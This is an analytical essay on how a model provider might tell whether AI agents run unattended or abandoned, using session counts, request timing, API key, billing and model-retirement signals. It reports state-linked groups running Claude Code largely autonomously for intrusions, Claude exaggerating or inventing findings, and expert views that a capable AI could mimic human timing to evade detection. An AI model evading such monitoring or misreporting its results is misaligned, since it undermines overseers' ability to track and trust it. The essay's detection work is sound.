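Anthropic's own employees were undoubtedly at work behind their Claude Code sessions, yet the average number of human interventions in those sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees were probably stepping in less because Claude needed less help, but an analyst who saw only the drop in interventions might have thought they were losing interest.

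A typical session contains few human messages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found about four turns in a typical interactive Claude Code session, with each prompt leading to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. If every action returns its result in a separate user message, a person writes only about one in eleven of the user messages. In a run of 100 actions, a randomly chosen call comes, on average, about 50 actions after the last human message.

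The ratio becomes more lopsided as people get better at the task. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise from the precision of their directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. An analyst who treated few prompts per action as a sign of neglect would therefore be more suspicious of experts than of beginners. The expertise ratings depend on Claude's reading of the transcripts, which Anthropic says is hard to validate at scale, but the actions and words are simple counts.

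Missing approvals are even weaker evidence that no human is involved than they were in February, when Claude Code still required manual approval by default and experienced users were already turning it off more often. By August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. On 14 August, it made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, with a classifier checking actions in place of the user. A session without manual approvals may therefore only mean that the user kept the default settings.

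Long turns have a similar problem. The longest Claude Code turns grew until early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation has much to do with how closely people were watching. An analyst who set a cut-off for suspiciously long turns in January would have had to revise it within weeks.

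The amount of human input also varies widely by product. In a 2026 report in its Economic Index series on how people use Claude, Anthropic compared the same kinds of output across products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt, even though the requests were similar.

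The pattern extends beyond blog posts. Claude rated its own freedom to make decisions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat app. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of this difference to people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest to a different mix of outputs. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. So a writer who moves from the chat app to Claude Code may send one message instead of 13 and care just as much about the article.

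These figures give an analyst a fair idea of what attended work can look like, but much less idea of how to recognise unattended work. The June study of expertise covered only interactive sessions, in which a person takes part by definition. Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use excluded from the study is "a substantial share of activity" and that it still needs a framework for measuring that use. Without comparable figures for sessions that a script starts, an analyst can't say how much more likely a single-prompt session is to be unattended than attended.

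### A call without a human and an agent without an operator

Even a correct judgment that no human is involved applies only to a single call. Some of the most autonomous groups of calls in the February study came from agents whose job was to keep people informed. One group monitored email and alerted operators to urgent business messages, and Claude scored it 7.5 out of 10 for autonomy. Another sent people reminders before meetings and scored 7.6. People may well have read those alerts and attended those meetings, even though nobody was steering the agents when they made the calls.

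The system prompt often contains signs of a human operator, such as an emergency contact or a tool for paging the engineer on duty. These are evidence that someone once expected to be reachable. The harness keeps sending them after that person leaves, so the analyst would need other evidence to know whether the contact or the tool still works.

If a heartbeat agent sends the same system prompt and template a thousand times, a thousand "no human" verdicts would be little better than one, because Claude would be judging almost the same text each time. A single exception could be much more informative. If the nine-hundredth conversation includes a message like "ignore the Leeds warehouse from now on, we sold it", someone who knows the business was still giving the agent instructions that day.

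## Reading the timing of requests

The timing of an agent's requests can indicate what triggered the agent, even when the text of the requests never changes. Timers tend to produce evenly spaced requests, while people break for meals, sleep and holidays. Several researchers have tried to use this difference to detect whether a person is involved. The method is fairly good at recognising timers but much worse at recognising people.

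### The coefficient of variation

The usual measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the mean gap. Dividing by the mean lets an analyst compare the regularity of a job that runs every minute with that of one that runs every day.

Suppose a heartbeat wakes an agent every 30 minutes, give or take about a minute. The mean gap is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is about 1, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.03. Now suppose a person sends eleven messages. Nine of the ten gaps between them last 4 minutes, and one lasts 840 minutes because the person goes home and comes back the next morning. The mean gap is 87.6 minutes and the standard deviation is about 251, so the coefficient is about 2.9.

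Nearly all of that irregularity comes from one night. Over the nine short gaps alone, the person would score 0, more regular than the heartbeat. A coefficient from a single afternoon is therefore of little use.

If events arrive independently at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, so the coefficient of variation is 1. Requests from many automated agents roughly follow this pattern. For example, an agent that answers a hotel's email runs whenever a guest writes, and guests don't coordinate. Its coefficient will be around 1, or higher if few guests write at night, even if nobody at the hotel has checked on the agent for a year.

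These invented examples show how poorly the score tracks human involvement:

| Traffic | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes, one request per run | 0.03 |
| Job at 9 a.m. on weekdays | 0.57 |
| Agent that wakes when random emails arrive | About 1 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes, six requests per run, ten seconds apart | 2.2 |
| Hourly job from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays | 2.7 |
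| Person with nine short gaps and one night off | 2.9 |

The office-hours job scores nearly as high as the person, although a timer starts every run. The coefficient does not account for the time of day at which each run began. A list of start times would quickly distinguish the two, because the job always starts on the hour.

The heartbeat that sends six requests per run runs as regularly as the one that sends a single request. Its score is high only because the analyst measured the gaps between requests instead of the gaps between runs. Agents that use tools nearly always send requests in bursts, so an analyst has to group the requests into runs before calculating the coefficient.

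### The Moltbook study

Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents were posting about their own consciousness and had founded a religion based on crustaceans. Commentators argued about whether people had prompted the posts. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which has a "heartbeat" that activates them at regular intervals, and Moltbook instructed them to wait at least four hours between visits.

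Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the coefficient of variation to separate agents that followed their heartbeat from agents that people had prompted. The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days, and Li scored only the 9,838 of 55,932 agents that had at least five posts. Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The upper cut-off is a problem because random arrivals would produce the same value. The median author scored 1.08. People could have been prompting about half of the agents at irregular times, but agents reacting to unpredictable events would score about the same.

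The lower cut-off is unreliable for authors with few posts. Five posts give only four gaps, so an author who posted at purely random moments would still score below 0.5 between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on which common formula for the standard deviation Li used. This becomes less likely with more posts, so the effect on the 15.3% depends on how many authors were close to the five-post minimum.

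Moltbook also recorded only what agents posted, and an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and posts half the time, at random, would score about 0.7, outside Li's autonomous group. A model provider sees more, because the agent has to call the model even to decide not to post.

The regular accounts don't fit the four-hour heartbeat very well either. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 for the irregular ones. At one post per visit, a four-hour heartbeat allows six posts a day, so many of the regular accounts probably ran on a faster timer or a separate script.

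Li compared the timing with other evidence of human influence. How regular the timing was had no significant association with promotional language, phrases that suggested a completed assignment, forced talk about being an AI, or characteristics of the owners' X accounts, such as follower counts. Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of an agent's behaviour. An operator could, for example, schedule advertisements on a timer or prompt thoughtful posts by hand. But the result leaves the timing labels without independent support, and Li acknowledges having no set of posts whose origin was known.

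Another of Li's analyses grouped posts by meaning and did find a connection, with spam coming mostly from irregular accounts. One group consisted of 118 identical posts offering to trade "karma", the site's measure of approval, and Li classified every author in it as very irregular. Li counts this as human influence, but identical text posted repeatedly is at least as likely to come from a script.

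### The Moltbook shutdown

Li relies mainly on a natural experiment to validate the timing labels. A security breach forced Moltbook offline, and when it came back on 3 February, every agent needed new login credentials. If the labels were right, human-operated and autonomous agents should have returned at different times.

Li reports that irregular accounts came back first after the outage. They made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. Regular agents took longer because their operators had to notice the outage and log them in again.

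Li also reports that the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the three days after it. Li's explanation is that heartbeat agents needed no manual setup and resumed before human operators returned.

Both sets of figures could be correct, because one covers six hours and the other three days. But the explanations contradict each other, because if the reset applied to every agent, no heartbeat agent could have resumed without a person. Li treats both results as support for the timing labels, so it's hard to see what result would have counted against them.

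The outage may also have created the pattern it was supposed to test. Suppose an agent posted every four hours for two days before a 44-hour shutdown and every four hours for two days after it. The one long gap would raise its coefficient to about 1.4, and it would count as human-influenced under Li's cut-offs. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second, but no correction for the outage. Established accounts that returned quickly would tend to look irregular, while accounts that joined after the restart would have no such gap. A three-day window that began after the restart would also exclude the gap. These effects could account for much of both results without any difference in who was operating the agents.

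Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Li calls it 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart. The introduction gives a start date one day later, which would fit 44 hours. With either start date, the site should have been down throughout 2 February, yet Li counts 101 comments that day from four of the busiest accounts. Li completed the study in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

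The login reset is better evidence of maintenance than of timing. Someone had to install the new credentials before an agent could post again, so any agent that returned probably had an operator, even if it had posted at regular intervals.

An agent's silence is harder to interpret. Of 629 authors whose timing looked autonomous in the first part of the study, 474 posted nothing in the later part. Li suggests that many were experiments their operators had abandoned. Some of those agents may have kept running on schedule and failing to log in. The model provider would then still be receiving their requests, even though Moltbook's public record showed no activity.

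### Regular and irregular automation

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a study of agents on Moltbook published that August, accepts part of Li's method, agreeing that regular timing can show that an account is automated. No person is likely to post exactly on the hour or half hour, day and night, for a week. But irregular timing is only evidence that a person may be involved. An agent might act off schedule because someone mentioned it, another program triggered it, or it hit a rate limit and tried again later. Its operator's laptop might also have shut down, or the account might have run out of tokens, the units of text that customers pay for.

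Lewis looked instead for activity too fast for a person. One agent, eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, and about 19% of the gaps between them were shorter than a second. Two comments of more than 700 characters each appeared less than a millisecond apart, so software must have sent them. The agent could still have had an operator, since Lewis describes its regular work as building a security tool for its user.

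Speed is even less informative to a model provider. When a tool finishes, the harness usually sends the result back immediately, whether a developer is watching every step or the company that owned the agent closed last year. Nearly all agents therefore look too fast to be human.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, had better labels than Li. They studied 303 job offers on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for tasks. The marketplace's server records whether each offer came through its website or through a channel meant for software. The median gap between the 99 offers from software channels was 240 seconds, compared with 2,021 seconds for offers from the website. The busiest account on a software channel posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds.

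These automated offers came in bursts. The 99 offers averaged about one every three and a half hours over the two-week study. If they had arrived at random, the median gap would have been about two and a half hours, but it was four minutes. Mehta and Deshkumar treat bursts as a sign of automation, whereas Li would treat such uneven timing as a sign of human influence. Mehta and Deshkumar could check their reading against the server's record of the channel.

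Their labels can also be wrong, because a person can send offers through a software channel and software can operate a web browser. Mehta and Deshkumar pooled all the accounts on each channel to calculate the medians, so the 240 seconds doesn't describe a typical agent.

Timing may be better at identifying software than at identifying people. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test website and recorded visits from six AI agent systems, three conventional web crawlers and human volunteers. The timing of requests helped to tell the agent systems apart. A simple classifier identified every type of visitor correctly when it combined timing with details of the network connection and of how each visitor used the page. But a website does not receive the same traffic as a model provider, and the researchers prompted all of the agents themselves, so the study did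 not test whether the classifier could tell agents with a person behind them from agents without one.

### Minutes of review between hours of work

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code to try to break into the computer systems of roughly 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

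Anthropic based the split on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information itself rather than writing explanations for someone to read.

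People stepped in at a few decision points. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and developing an exploit, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and then a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what the group would keep.

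People account for between 1% and 14% of the time in these examples. The estimate of 10% to 20% is for the whole campaign, in which people also chose the targets and set up the operation. Anthropic does not show how it reached that estimate. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts among outside researchers.

The estimate could easily miss human work, because Anthropic saw only the group's use of Claude. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so somebody had to check which stolen passwords worked. Anthropic also believes that the group handed its access to other teams after the initial break-ins, and those teams may have worked for weeks without using Claude.

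Even so, GTG-1002 is a more promising example for an analyst than Moltbook, because the analyst knows where in the work the relevant pauses occur. When Claude finishes a report and can't continue without approval, the length of the pause may reflect how long a person took to respond. If the pauses last a few minutes during the day but stretch until morning when a report arrives at midnight, someone is probably reading the reports. A program that approves everything would respond just as quickly at midnight. Bollinger and colleagues describe a similar mixed tempo when AI works under human direction, with a person issuing a command and waiting for the result before issuing the next.

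Pauses within a task can also suggest that a person is involved. Reading a small file takes a fraction of a second. If the result comes back six minutes after Claude requests it, the harness may have been waiting for someone to approve the action, although the computer might also have gone to sleep. An analyst would need to know roughly how long each tool usually takes, since six minutes is normal for a large software build.

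Many operators don't put a person at any such point. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect material from the web, including US military and government sites. Nobody took part in the individual runs, and the group's collection and research systems kept working while their owners were away. The owners still developed the tools, used the results and carried out some intrusions themselves.

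GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group in the same report, had automated much of its work, from building malware to sending phishing emails. Its human operator stepped in mainly to refine Claude Code's instructions. An analyst who timed only the automated runs would see almost none of this person's work.

### Daily and weekly rhythms

People's habits also show up over longer periods. In its 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that personal use made up around 35% of conversations in its chat app and Cowork on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and people most often asked for advice about sleep around 5 a.m. In the United States, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

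Personal use also rose on weekends in traffic sent directly through Anthropic's API, though from a lower starting point. API traffic therefore follows people's weekly routines to some extent, even though software sends it.

These rhythms may come from end users rather than an operator. A recipe app's requests could still peak before dinner two years after its developer abandoned it, and an abandoned tax assistant could still be busiest in mid-April.

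An analyst can learn more from the timing of an agent's requests when the agent has no end users. If a coding agent works on a company's private software, starts at a slightly different time each morning and stops on national holidays, an employee is probably starting it. But an agent that processes invoices might also stop on holidays because no invoices arrive, and a trading agent might follow the hours of a stock exchange. The analyst would have to read the requests, or at least know what the agent is for, to tell these cases apart.

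A lack of rhythm is also ambiguous. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a data backup that is normal during business hours but suspicious at 3 a.m. if it goes to an external server. But 3 a.m. is a sensible time for many automated jobs because fewer people need the computers then. The analyst may not know the operator's local time either, since the network address often gives only the location of a rented server.

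### Imitation

Bollinger and colleagues asked three experts, two in cybersecurity and one in AI safety, whether timing could distinguish an autonomous AI from one under human direction. All three were sceptical, because attackers and defenders have competed over timing clues for years and a capable AI could probably imitate human patterns. The paper rates continuous activity at an inhuman pace as of low value for detection, although such activity might still expose less sophisticated systems. The experts had more confidence in clues from an AI's output, such as work far more thorough than the task required.

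They were mostly considering AI systems that try to avoid detection. An abandoned agent usually has no reason to imitate anyone. It keeps the timer its operator set, and nobody is left to disguise its traffic, so the risk of deliberate imitation is probably small.

Some abandoned agents will look human anyway because their operators built random delays into them. A marketing agent might wait a random number of minutes before replying so that customers think they are talking to a person, and it would keep doing so after the marketer left. Developers also add random delays for technical reasons, such as to stop hundreds of jobs from starting at the same moment.

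The AI safety expert raised a more basic objection, which applies even when nobody is hiding anything. An autonomous agent with no deadline might divide its work into ordinary steps whose timing could resemble a person's, leaving no difference to detect. Timing also can't distinguish an unattended heartbeat agent from an abandoned one while the unattended agent's operator has no need to change anything.

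Only an intervention would distinguish a scheduled agent that someone still oversees from one that nobody does, and some interventions change the schedule. If an agent has run every half hour for eight months and then starts running every hour, someone may have edited the timer to save money. An automatic update to the harness could also have changed the default, so the analyst would want to check whether other customers' agents changed on the same day.

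## Checking whether anyone maintains the agent

Maintenance is a better guide than prompting to whether an agent still has an operator, because even unattended agents need it. Passwords expire, suppliers change their invoice formats, and model providers withdraw old models. When such a change breaks an agent, it gets fixed only if someone still maintains it.

Maintenance can be rare; a simple agent might need only an hour of it a year. How much an analyst can conclude from a period without visible changes depends on how often operators normally make them. Suppose the operators of one kind of agent make a visible change every four months on average, at random times. About 22% of these maintained agents would show no change in any six-month period, and about 5% would show none in any year. If the average were one change every two years, about 61% would show no change in a year.

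No provider appears to have published these rates, and nobody appears to have tested signs of maintenance on agents confirmed to be abandoned. Providers do publish their rules on keys, billing and model retirement, and several victims of key theft have described their experiences. Everything else here is inference about how a neglected agent would probably behave.

### Signs in the traffic

The easiest sign to check is whether the agent's instructions have changed. Many harnesses insert today's date or a list of recent files into the system prompt, so the analyst has to remove such details before comparing January's prompt with June's. A prompt that stays the same for months may still be right. An outdated prompt is stronger evidence of neglect, for instance if a shop's agent still offers customers a discount that ended 18 months ago. A changed prompt doesn't necessarily mean that someone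 is looking after that particular agent, because a software vendor may update the template for all its customers at once.

Repeated failure is probably a better sign that nobody maintains an agent than an unchanged prompt is. Suppose the password for a shop's returns inbox expires, and the agent that reads the inbox gets the same login error every half hour. After 30 days, it has failed 1,440 times. Repetition across hundreds of accounts helped Anthropic find distillation campaigns, but here the analyst is looking for repetition by one agent over time.

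The analyst should count the days on which the agent failed rather than the number of failed attempts, because a model can retry a broken command 40 times in ten minutes while a developer is at lunch. It also matters whether the failure stops the agent from doing its job. If the agent still answers customers and only fails to post a copy of each reply to a deleted chat channel, the operator may have decided the error isn't worth fixing. If the agent has been unable to read the inbox for a month, probably no one still relies on it.

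Unanswered questions provide similar evidence. Suppose an agent ends Monday's run by asking, "The shop's domain expires in 14 days. Should I renew it?" Tuesday's run starts from the usual template and ends with the same question, now with 13 days left. Two weeks later, the agent reports that the website is down. The missing reply alone would be weak evidence, because the operator could have read the question and renewed the domain without answering. But the domain expired, so apparently nobody acted.

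Even then, the operator may not have seen the question. A script that runs an agent overnight may save the files the agent produced and discard its closing message. The operator might reply within the hour if the provider wrote to them.

Outdated client software is the weakest of these signs. Requests to the Claude API include the client's version number and a version of the API itself, such as 2026-10-21. But many developers deliberately keep an old version so that an update can't break a working system, and other software updates itself with nobody watching. Old versions can eventually cause failures that a person has to fix. In *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one commenter guessed that older copies of OpenClaw and OpenCode were rejecting Google's new API keys because they recognised only the old format. If so, an operator who installed a new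 key would also have to update the harness.

### Two kinds of stale key

"Stale key" can mean a key that nobody has used for a long time, which administrators look for so they can delete it, or a key that has been in constant use for years without anyone rotating it (replacing it with a new one). A running agent uses its key every time it calls the model, so only the second kind can be evidence about whether someone maintains the agent.

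Providers' records are often designed to help administrators find unused keys. OpenAI's *Admin* reference lists a creation time, an expiry time and a last-use time for administrators' keys. ExOpenAI, an open-source library for calling OpenAI's API, also lists a last-use time for ordinary project keys, and OpenRouter records one for each of its keys. Anthropic's *List API Keys* includes each key's creation time, expiry, status and, where recorded, creator, but no last-use time. Anthropic's customers can instead export their usage by key and model. An agent on a half-hour timer will always have used its key within the last half hour, whether or not anyone maintains it.

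The creation date is more useful. If an agent has used the same key since March 2024, nobody has rotated it in that time. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends rotating keys periodically, but plenty of attentive operators presumably skip this chore. A new key is stronger evidence that someone maintains the agent than an old key is that nobody does. When an agent with the same instructions and tools moves to a new key, someone probably created and installed it, although large companies can automate this as well.

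A key's lifetime, which is set when the key is created, determines whether its operator ever has to act. A customer creating a key in Anthropic's console can choose 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or "Never", and can't change this later. An organisation can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the "Never" option. If a key's lifetime is at least 14 days, Anthropic emails its creator seven days before it expires. Once the key has expired, requests made with it return a 401 (authentication failed) error.

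A 30-day key would therefore cut off an abandoned agent within a month, while a key without an expiry date could keep working for years. A new expiry policy may not help with existing keys. Under Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy*, limits are off by default and apply only to keys created after an administrator turns them on.

Whether an agent keeps its access after its maintainers leave also depends on who owns the API key. Anthropic's personal keys stop working when their owner loses access to the organisation. Its older workspace keys belong to no particular person and keep working after their creator leaves. For automated work, Anthropic recommends a key that belongs to a service account, an identity for software instead of a person. This is sensible because a company doesn't want its invoices to stop when an employee resigns, but it also means that an unattended agent with the recommended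 setup can keep running after everyone who understands it has left. A personal key offers a little more protection if somebody removes departing employees from the organisation, which may not happen if the whole company closes.

Some agents no longer need a permanent key. With Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a program proves its identity through a service such as the customer's cloud platform and receives a short-lived token, which the software replaces before it expires. An analyst who saw new credentials every day might conclude that someone was maintaining the agent, even if no one had touched it since setting it up two years ago.

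### Sign-ins, members and limits

People have to sign in to the provider's website to create keys, pay bills or add colleagues, so some evidence of maintenance is found outside the traffic sent to the model. OpenAI's audit log for customers covers nearly 150 types of event, including successful sign-ins, changes to rate limits, and the addition or removal of members. It also records whether a change came from a signed-in session or an API key. Session records include a network address and may include an email address. A rate limit increase made from a session is therefore fairly good evidence that a person was at work that day.

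The person who signs in to an account may not be the one who looks after the agent. An accountant who downloads receipts each month signs in regularly, and so does a developer working on an unrelated project. These sign-ins suggest that somebody at the organisation would read a message, but that person may never have heard of the agent. If the account has only one agent, a recent sign-in is stronger evidence that someone maintains it.

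A long gap between sign-ins suggests that nobody maintains the agent, but less strongly than a sign-in suggests that somebody does. A developer who monitors an agent with the company's own tools may have no reason to open the provider's console for a year. When a company removes the developer who built an agent from its account, the agent loses a likely maintainer, but the removal also confirms that an administrator is still managing the account.

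Bounced email may be more informative than missing sign-ins. Providers routinely send notices about expiring keys, failed payments and model retirements. Few of these need a reply, so a lack of replies means little, but a permanent bounce suggests that the address no longer exists. However, a developer's old address could bounce while a successor maintains the agent. If the addresses of the owner, the billing contact and the key's creator all bounce, the provider probably can't reach anyone. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens or how many of the agents involved are abandoned.

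### Prepaid credit and automatic top-up

Payment limits how long many abandoned agents can run. Customers with new OpenAI API accounts buy credit in advance, with a minimum purchase of $5 and a default of $10. The credit expires after one year, or after 180 days if the customer bought it in Japan after 13 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*.

Suppose an operator buys $10 of credit and then forgets about the agent. If the agent costs $2 a month, it runs for five months. If it costs 50 cents a month, the money would last 20 months, but the credit expires after 12. In both cases, the agent stops within a year unless someone buys more credit.

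However, OpenAI turns on automatic top-up by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, and charges the card again whenever the balance falls below a threshold. The $2 agent can run for as long as the card works. Customers can set a monthly cap on automatic purchases, but a $20 cap would never affect an agent that costs $2. It would mainly limit the damage from a fault or theft.

When an automatic payment fails, OpenAI emails the customer, and the agent stops soon after the balance runs out. A quick manual purchase or a new card suggests that someone noticed. Successful automatic payments are much weaker evidence, because they require no one to act. A company's card can keep working after the developer who entered it has left, and some banks automatically send merchants new card details.

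An operator can try to end an arrangement but unintentionally leave the agent running. OpenAI's *Canceling API pay-as-you-go service* explains that cancelling a prepaid plan turns off automatic top-up but lets the customer keep using the remaining credit. If the operator forgets to stop the timer, the agent will spend that credit, and the analyst would see a deliberate cancellation followed by months of normal traffic.

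Google also sells prepaid credit. When the credit runs out, requests return a 402 error, and Google advises customers to add credit instead of retrying, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation. An agent on a timer may well retry anyway. Weeks of these errors would suggest that nobody is paying for the agent or has noticed that it is still sending requests.

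### When an old key becomes busy again

Renewed activity on a quiet account can come from a thief as well as from a returning operator. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer's post on Google's forum, describes a small prototype that had been idle since November 2025. On 28 April 2026, someone other than the developer used its key to run up about $6,000 in charges in roughly 40 minutes. Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards.

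A design flaw made this kind of theft easier at Google. For years, developers put Google Maps keys in the public code of their websites, as Google had told them to. Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reports that if a colleague later enabled the Gemini API in the same project, an unrestricted Maps key could also call Gemini, and its owner got no warning. The security company found nearly 3,000 keys exposed this way. Thieves only had to copy one from a web page, according to the company's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026).

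Two other forum posts involve much older keys and projects. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop's website wrote that someone had made more than 600,000 Gemini calls with a Maps key from 2021. The shop's usual bill was about $44 a month, but in June 2026 Google charged its card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a company described a similar theft through a project it had left untouched since 2018.

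These accounts come from people disputing their bills, who had a strong reason to stress that they had done nothing wrong. Still, all three owners noticed and complained. Their projects had been idle or neglected, but a provider could have reached the owners.

An account in active use can also have its key stolen. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reported that charges on one stolen key reached $82,314 in two days in February 2026. The key belonged to a three-person company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google services.

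A thief who runs up charges this fast is easy to notice. A more patient thief could use an abandoned account to run a single modest agent, and the analyst would see new instructions, newer client software and paid bills, which are normally signs of maintenance. To tell the difference, the analyst can check what happened to the old agent. Someone who maintains it will usually repair or replace it, but a thief has no reason to touch it and may leave it failing every half hour alongside the new work.

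Since 7 May 2026, Google has blocked unrestricted keys that have long been dormant. This should prevent some thefts like the one in April, but it doesn't stop an abandoned agent that is still running, because the agent's requests keep its key active.

### Model retirement as a test

Most signs of maintenance appear only when an operator happens to change something. A provider can also force a change, as Moltbook did when it reset every agent's login, and see which agents recover. Providers already force such a change whenever they retire a model, though they do it to free up computing capacity or move customers to newer models, not to look for abandoned agents.

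Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it emails customers using the model through the Claude API. After retirement, requests for the model return a 404 error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Requests to retired models on Google's cloud typically return the same error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with only three months between the notice on 14 October 2026 and the shutdown on 14 January 2027, so an analyst should still check the dates for each model. A failure after six months' notice is better evidence of neglect than a failure after two weeks' notice, since an attentive operator could easily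 miss a two-week deadline while on holiday.

Automation platforms don't necessarily replace a retired model for their users. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they opened the affected steps and chose another model.

In this hypothetical example, two shops each run an inbox agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a heartbeat every half hour. One shop still has a developer, and the other closed in the spring. The model retirement dates below are real.

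| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Agent with a developer | Agent of the closed shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Announces the retirement and emails customers | No change | No change |
| 20 October | | Sends test messages to Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | No change |
| 27 October | | Switches to Sonnet 5.5 | No change |
| 30 November | Retires Sonnet 4.5 | Works normally | Starts to get 404 errors |
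| 5 December | | Works normally | Has failed about 240 times |

Until 20 October, the analyst cannot use this test to tell the two agents apart. From then on, the first agent has shown signs of maintenance, but the second might belong to a busy developer who plans to switch in the last week. Even the first error on 30 November is weak evidence that nobody maintains the second agent, because some operators ignore emails and fix things only when they break.

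The following days are more informative. 30 November was a Monday, so by Saturday the second agent had failed through an entire working week. If the shop were still open, someone would probably have noticed that returns were piling up. But an agent that writes a monthly report could fail for a whole week without anyone noticing. The less often people need an agent's output, the longer the analyst has to wait before concluding that no one maintains the agent.

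The closed shop's agent might have stopped sending requests at the first error, since some harnesses shut down when a call fails. The analyst would learn less from silence than from a long run of errors, because the requests would also stop if an operator had moved the agent or turned it off on purpose.

Anthropic could use its logs to measure how well this test works. It could count the accounts still requesting Sonnet 4.5 a week after the retirement, then check how many had switched to a working model after two weeks, a month and three months. The accounts that recovered would give a rough idea of how long maintained agents stay broken. Anthropic has not published such figures, and it seems no other provider has either.

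Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude also set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic tells customers of all cloud platforms to check which dates apply rather than rely on an email. These customers may have had less warning, so a failure on a cloud platform should count as somewhat weaker evidence that nobody maintains the agent.

Another drawback is that any one agent rarely faces a model retirement. Claude Opus 4.1 has an identifier dated 5 August 2025, and Anthropic retired it exactly a year later. Claude Haiku 3 lasted just over two years. If an operator moved an agent to Claude Fable 5.2 on its release in November 2026 and then abandoned it, the test would come no earlier than 9 November 2027.

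Other forced changes can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI scheduled both its reusable prompts and Agent Builder to shut down on 30 November 2026. Reusable prompts let customers keep an agent's instructions on OpenAI's servers, so customers had to move those instructions into their own code. On 19 June, Google stopped accepting unrestricted Gemini API keys, and their owners had to restrict or replace them.

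That deadline may have cut off some agents whose operators were paying attention. In *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026*, a customer who had received Google's warning described checking every project in the organisation without finding the key it mentioned. The warning may have been a mistake, but if an agent was using that key, it would have failed even though a person had read the email and tried to act on it.

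A forced change may also never happen. Truffle Security reported that Google planned to reject all standard keys, including restricted ones, in September 2026. On 26 September, Tech Dev Notes reported that Google had removed the notice of this plan from its documentation. An analyst who assumed Google had enforced the deadline would have concluded in October that every agent still using a standard key had passed a test, when there may have been no test.

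### How a neglected agent can pass

Some providers now switch customers to a newer model instead of letting requests to a retired one fail. From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* lists automatic upgrades for standard deployments of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before the model's retirement there. An abandoned agent on either service could keep running on a different model without errors.

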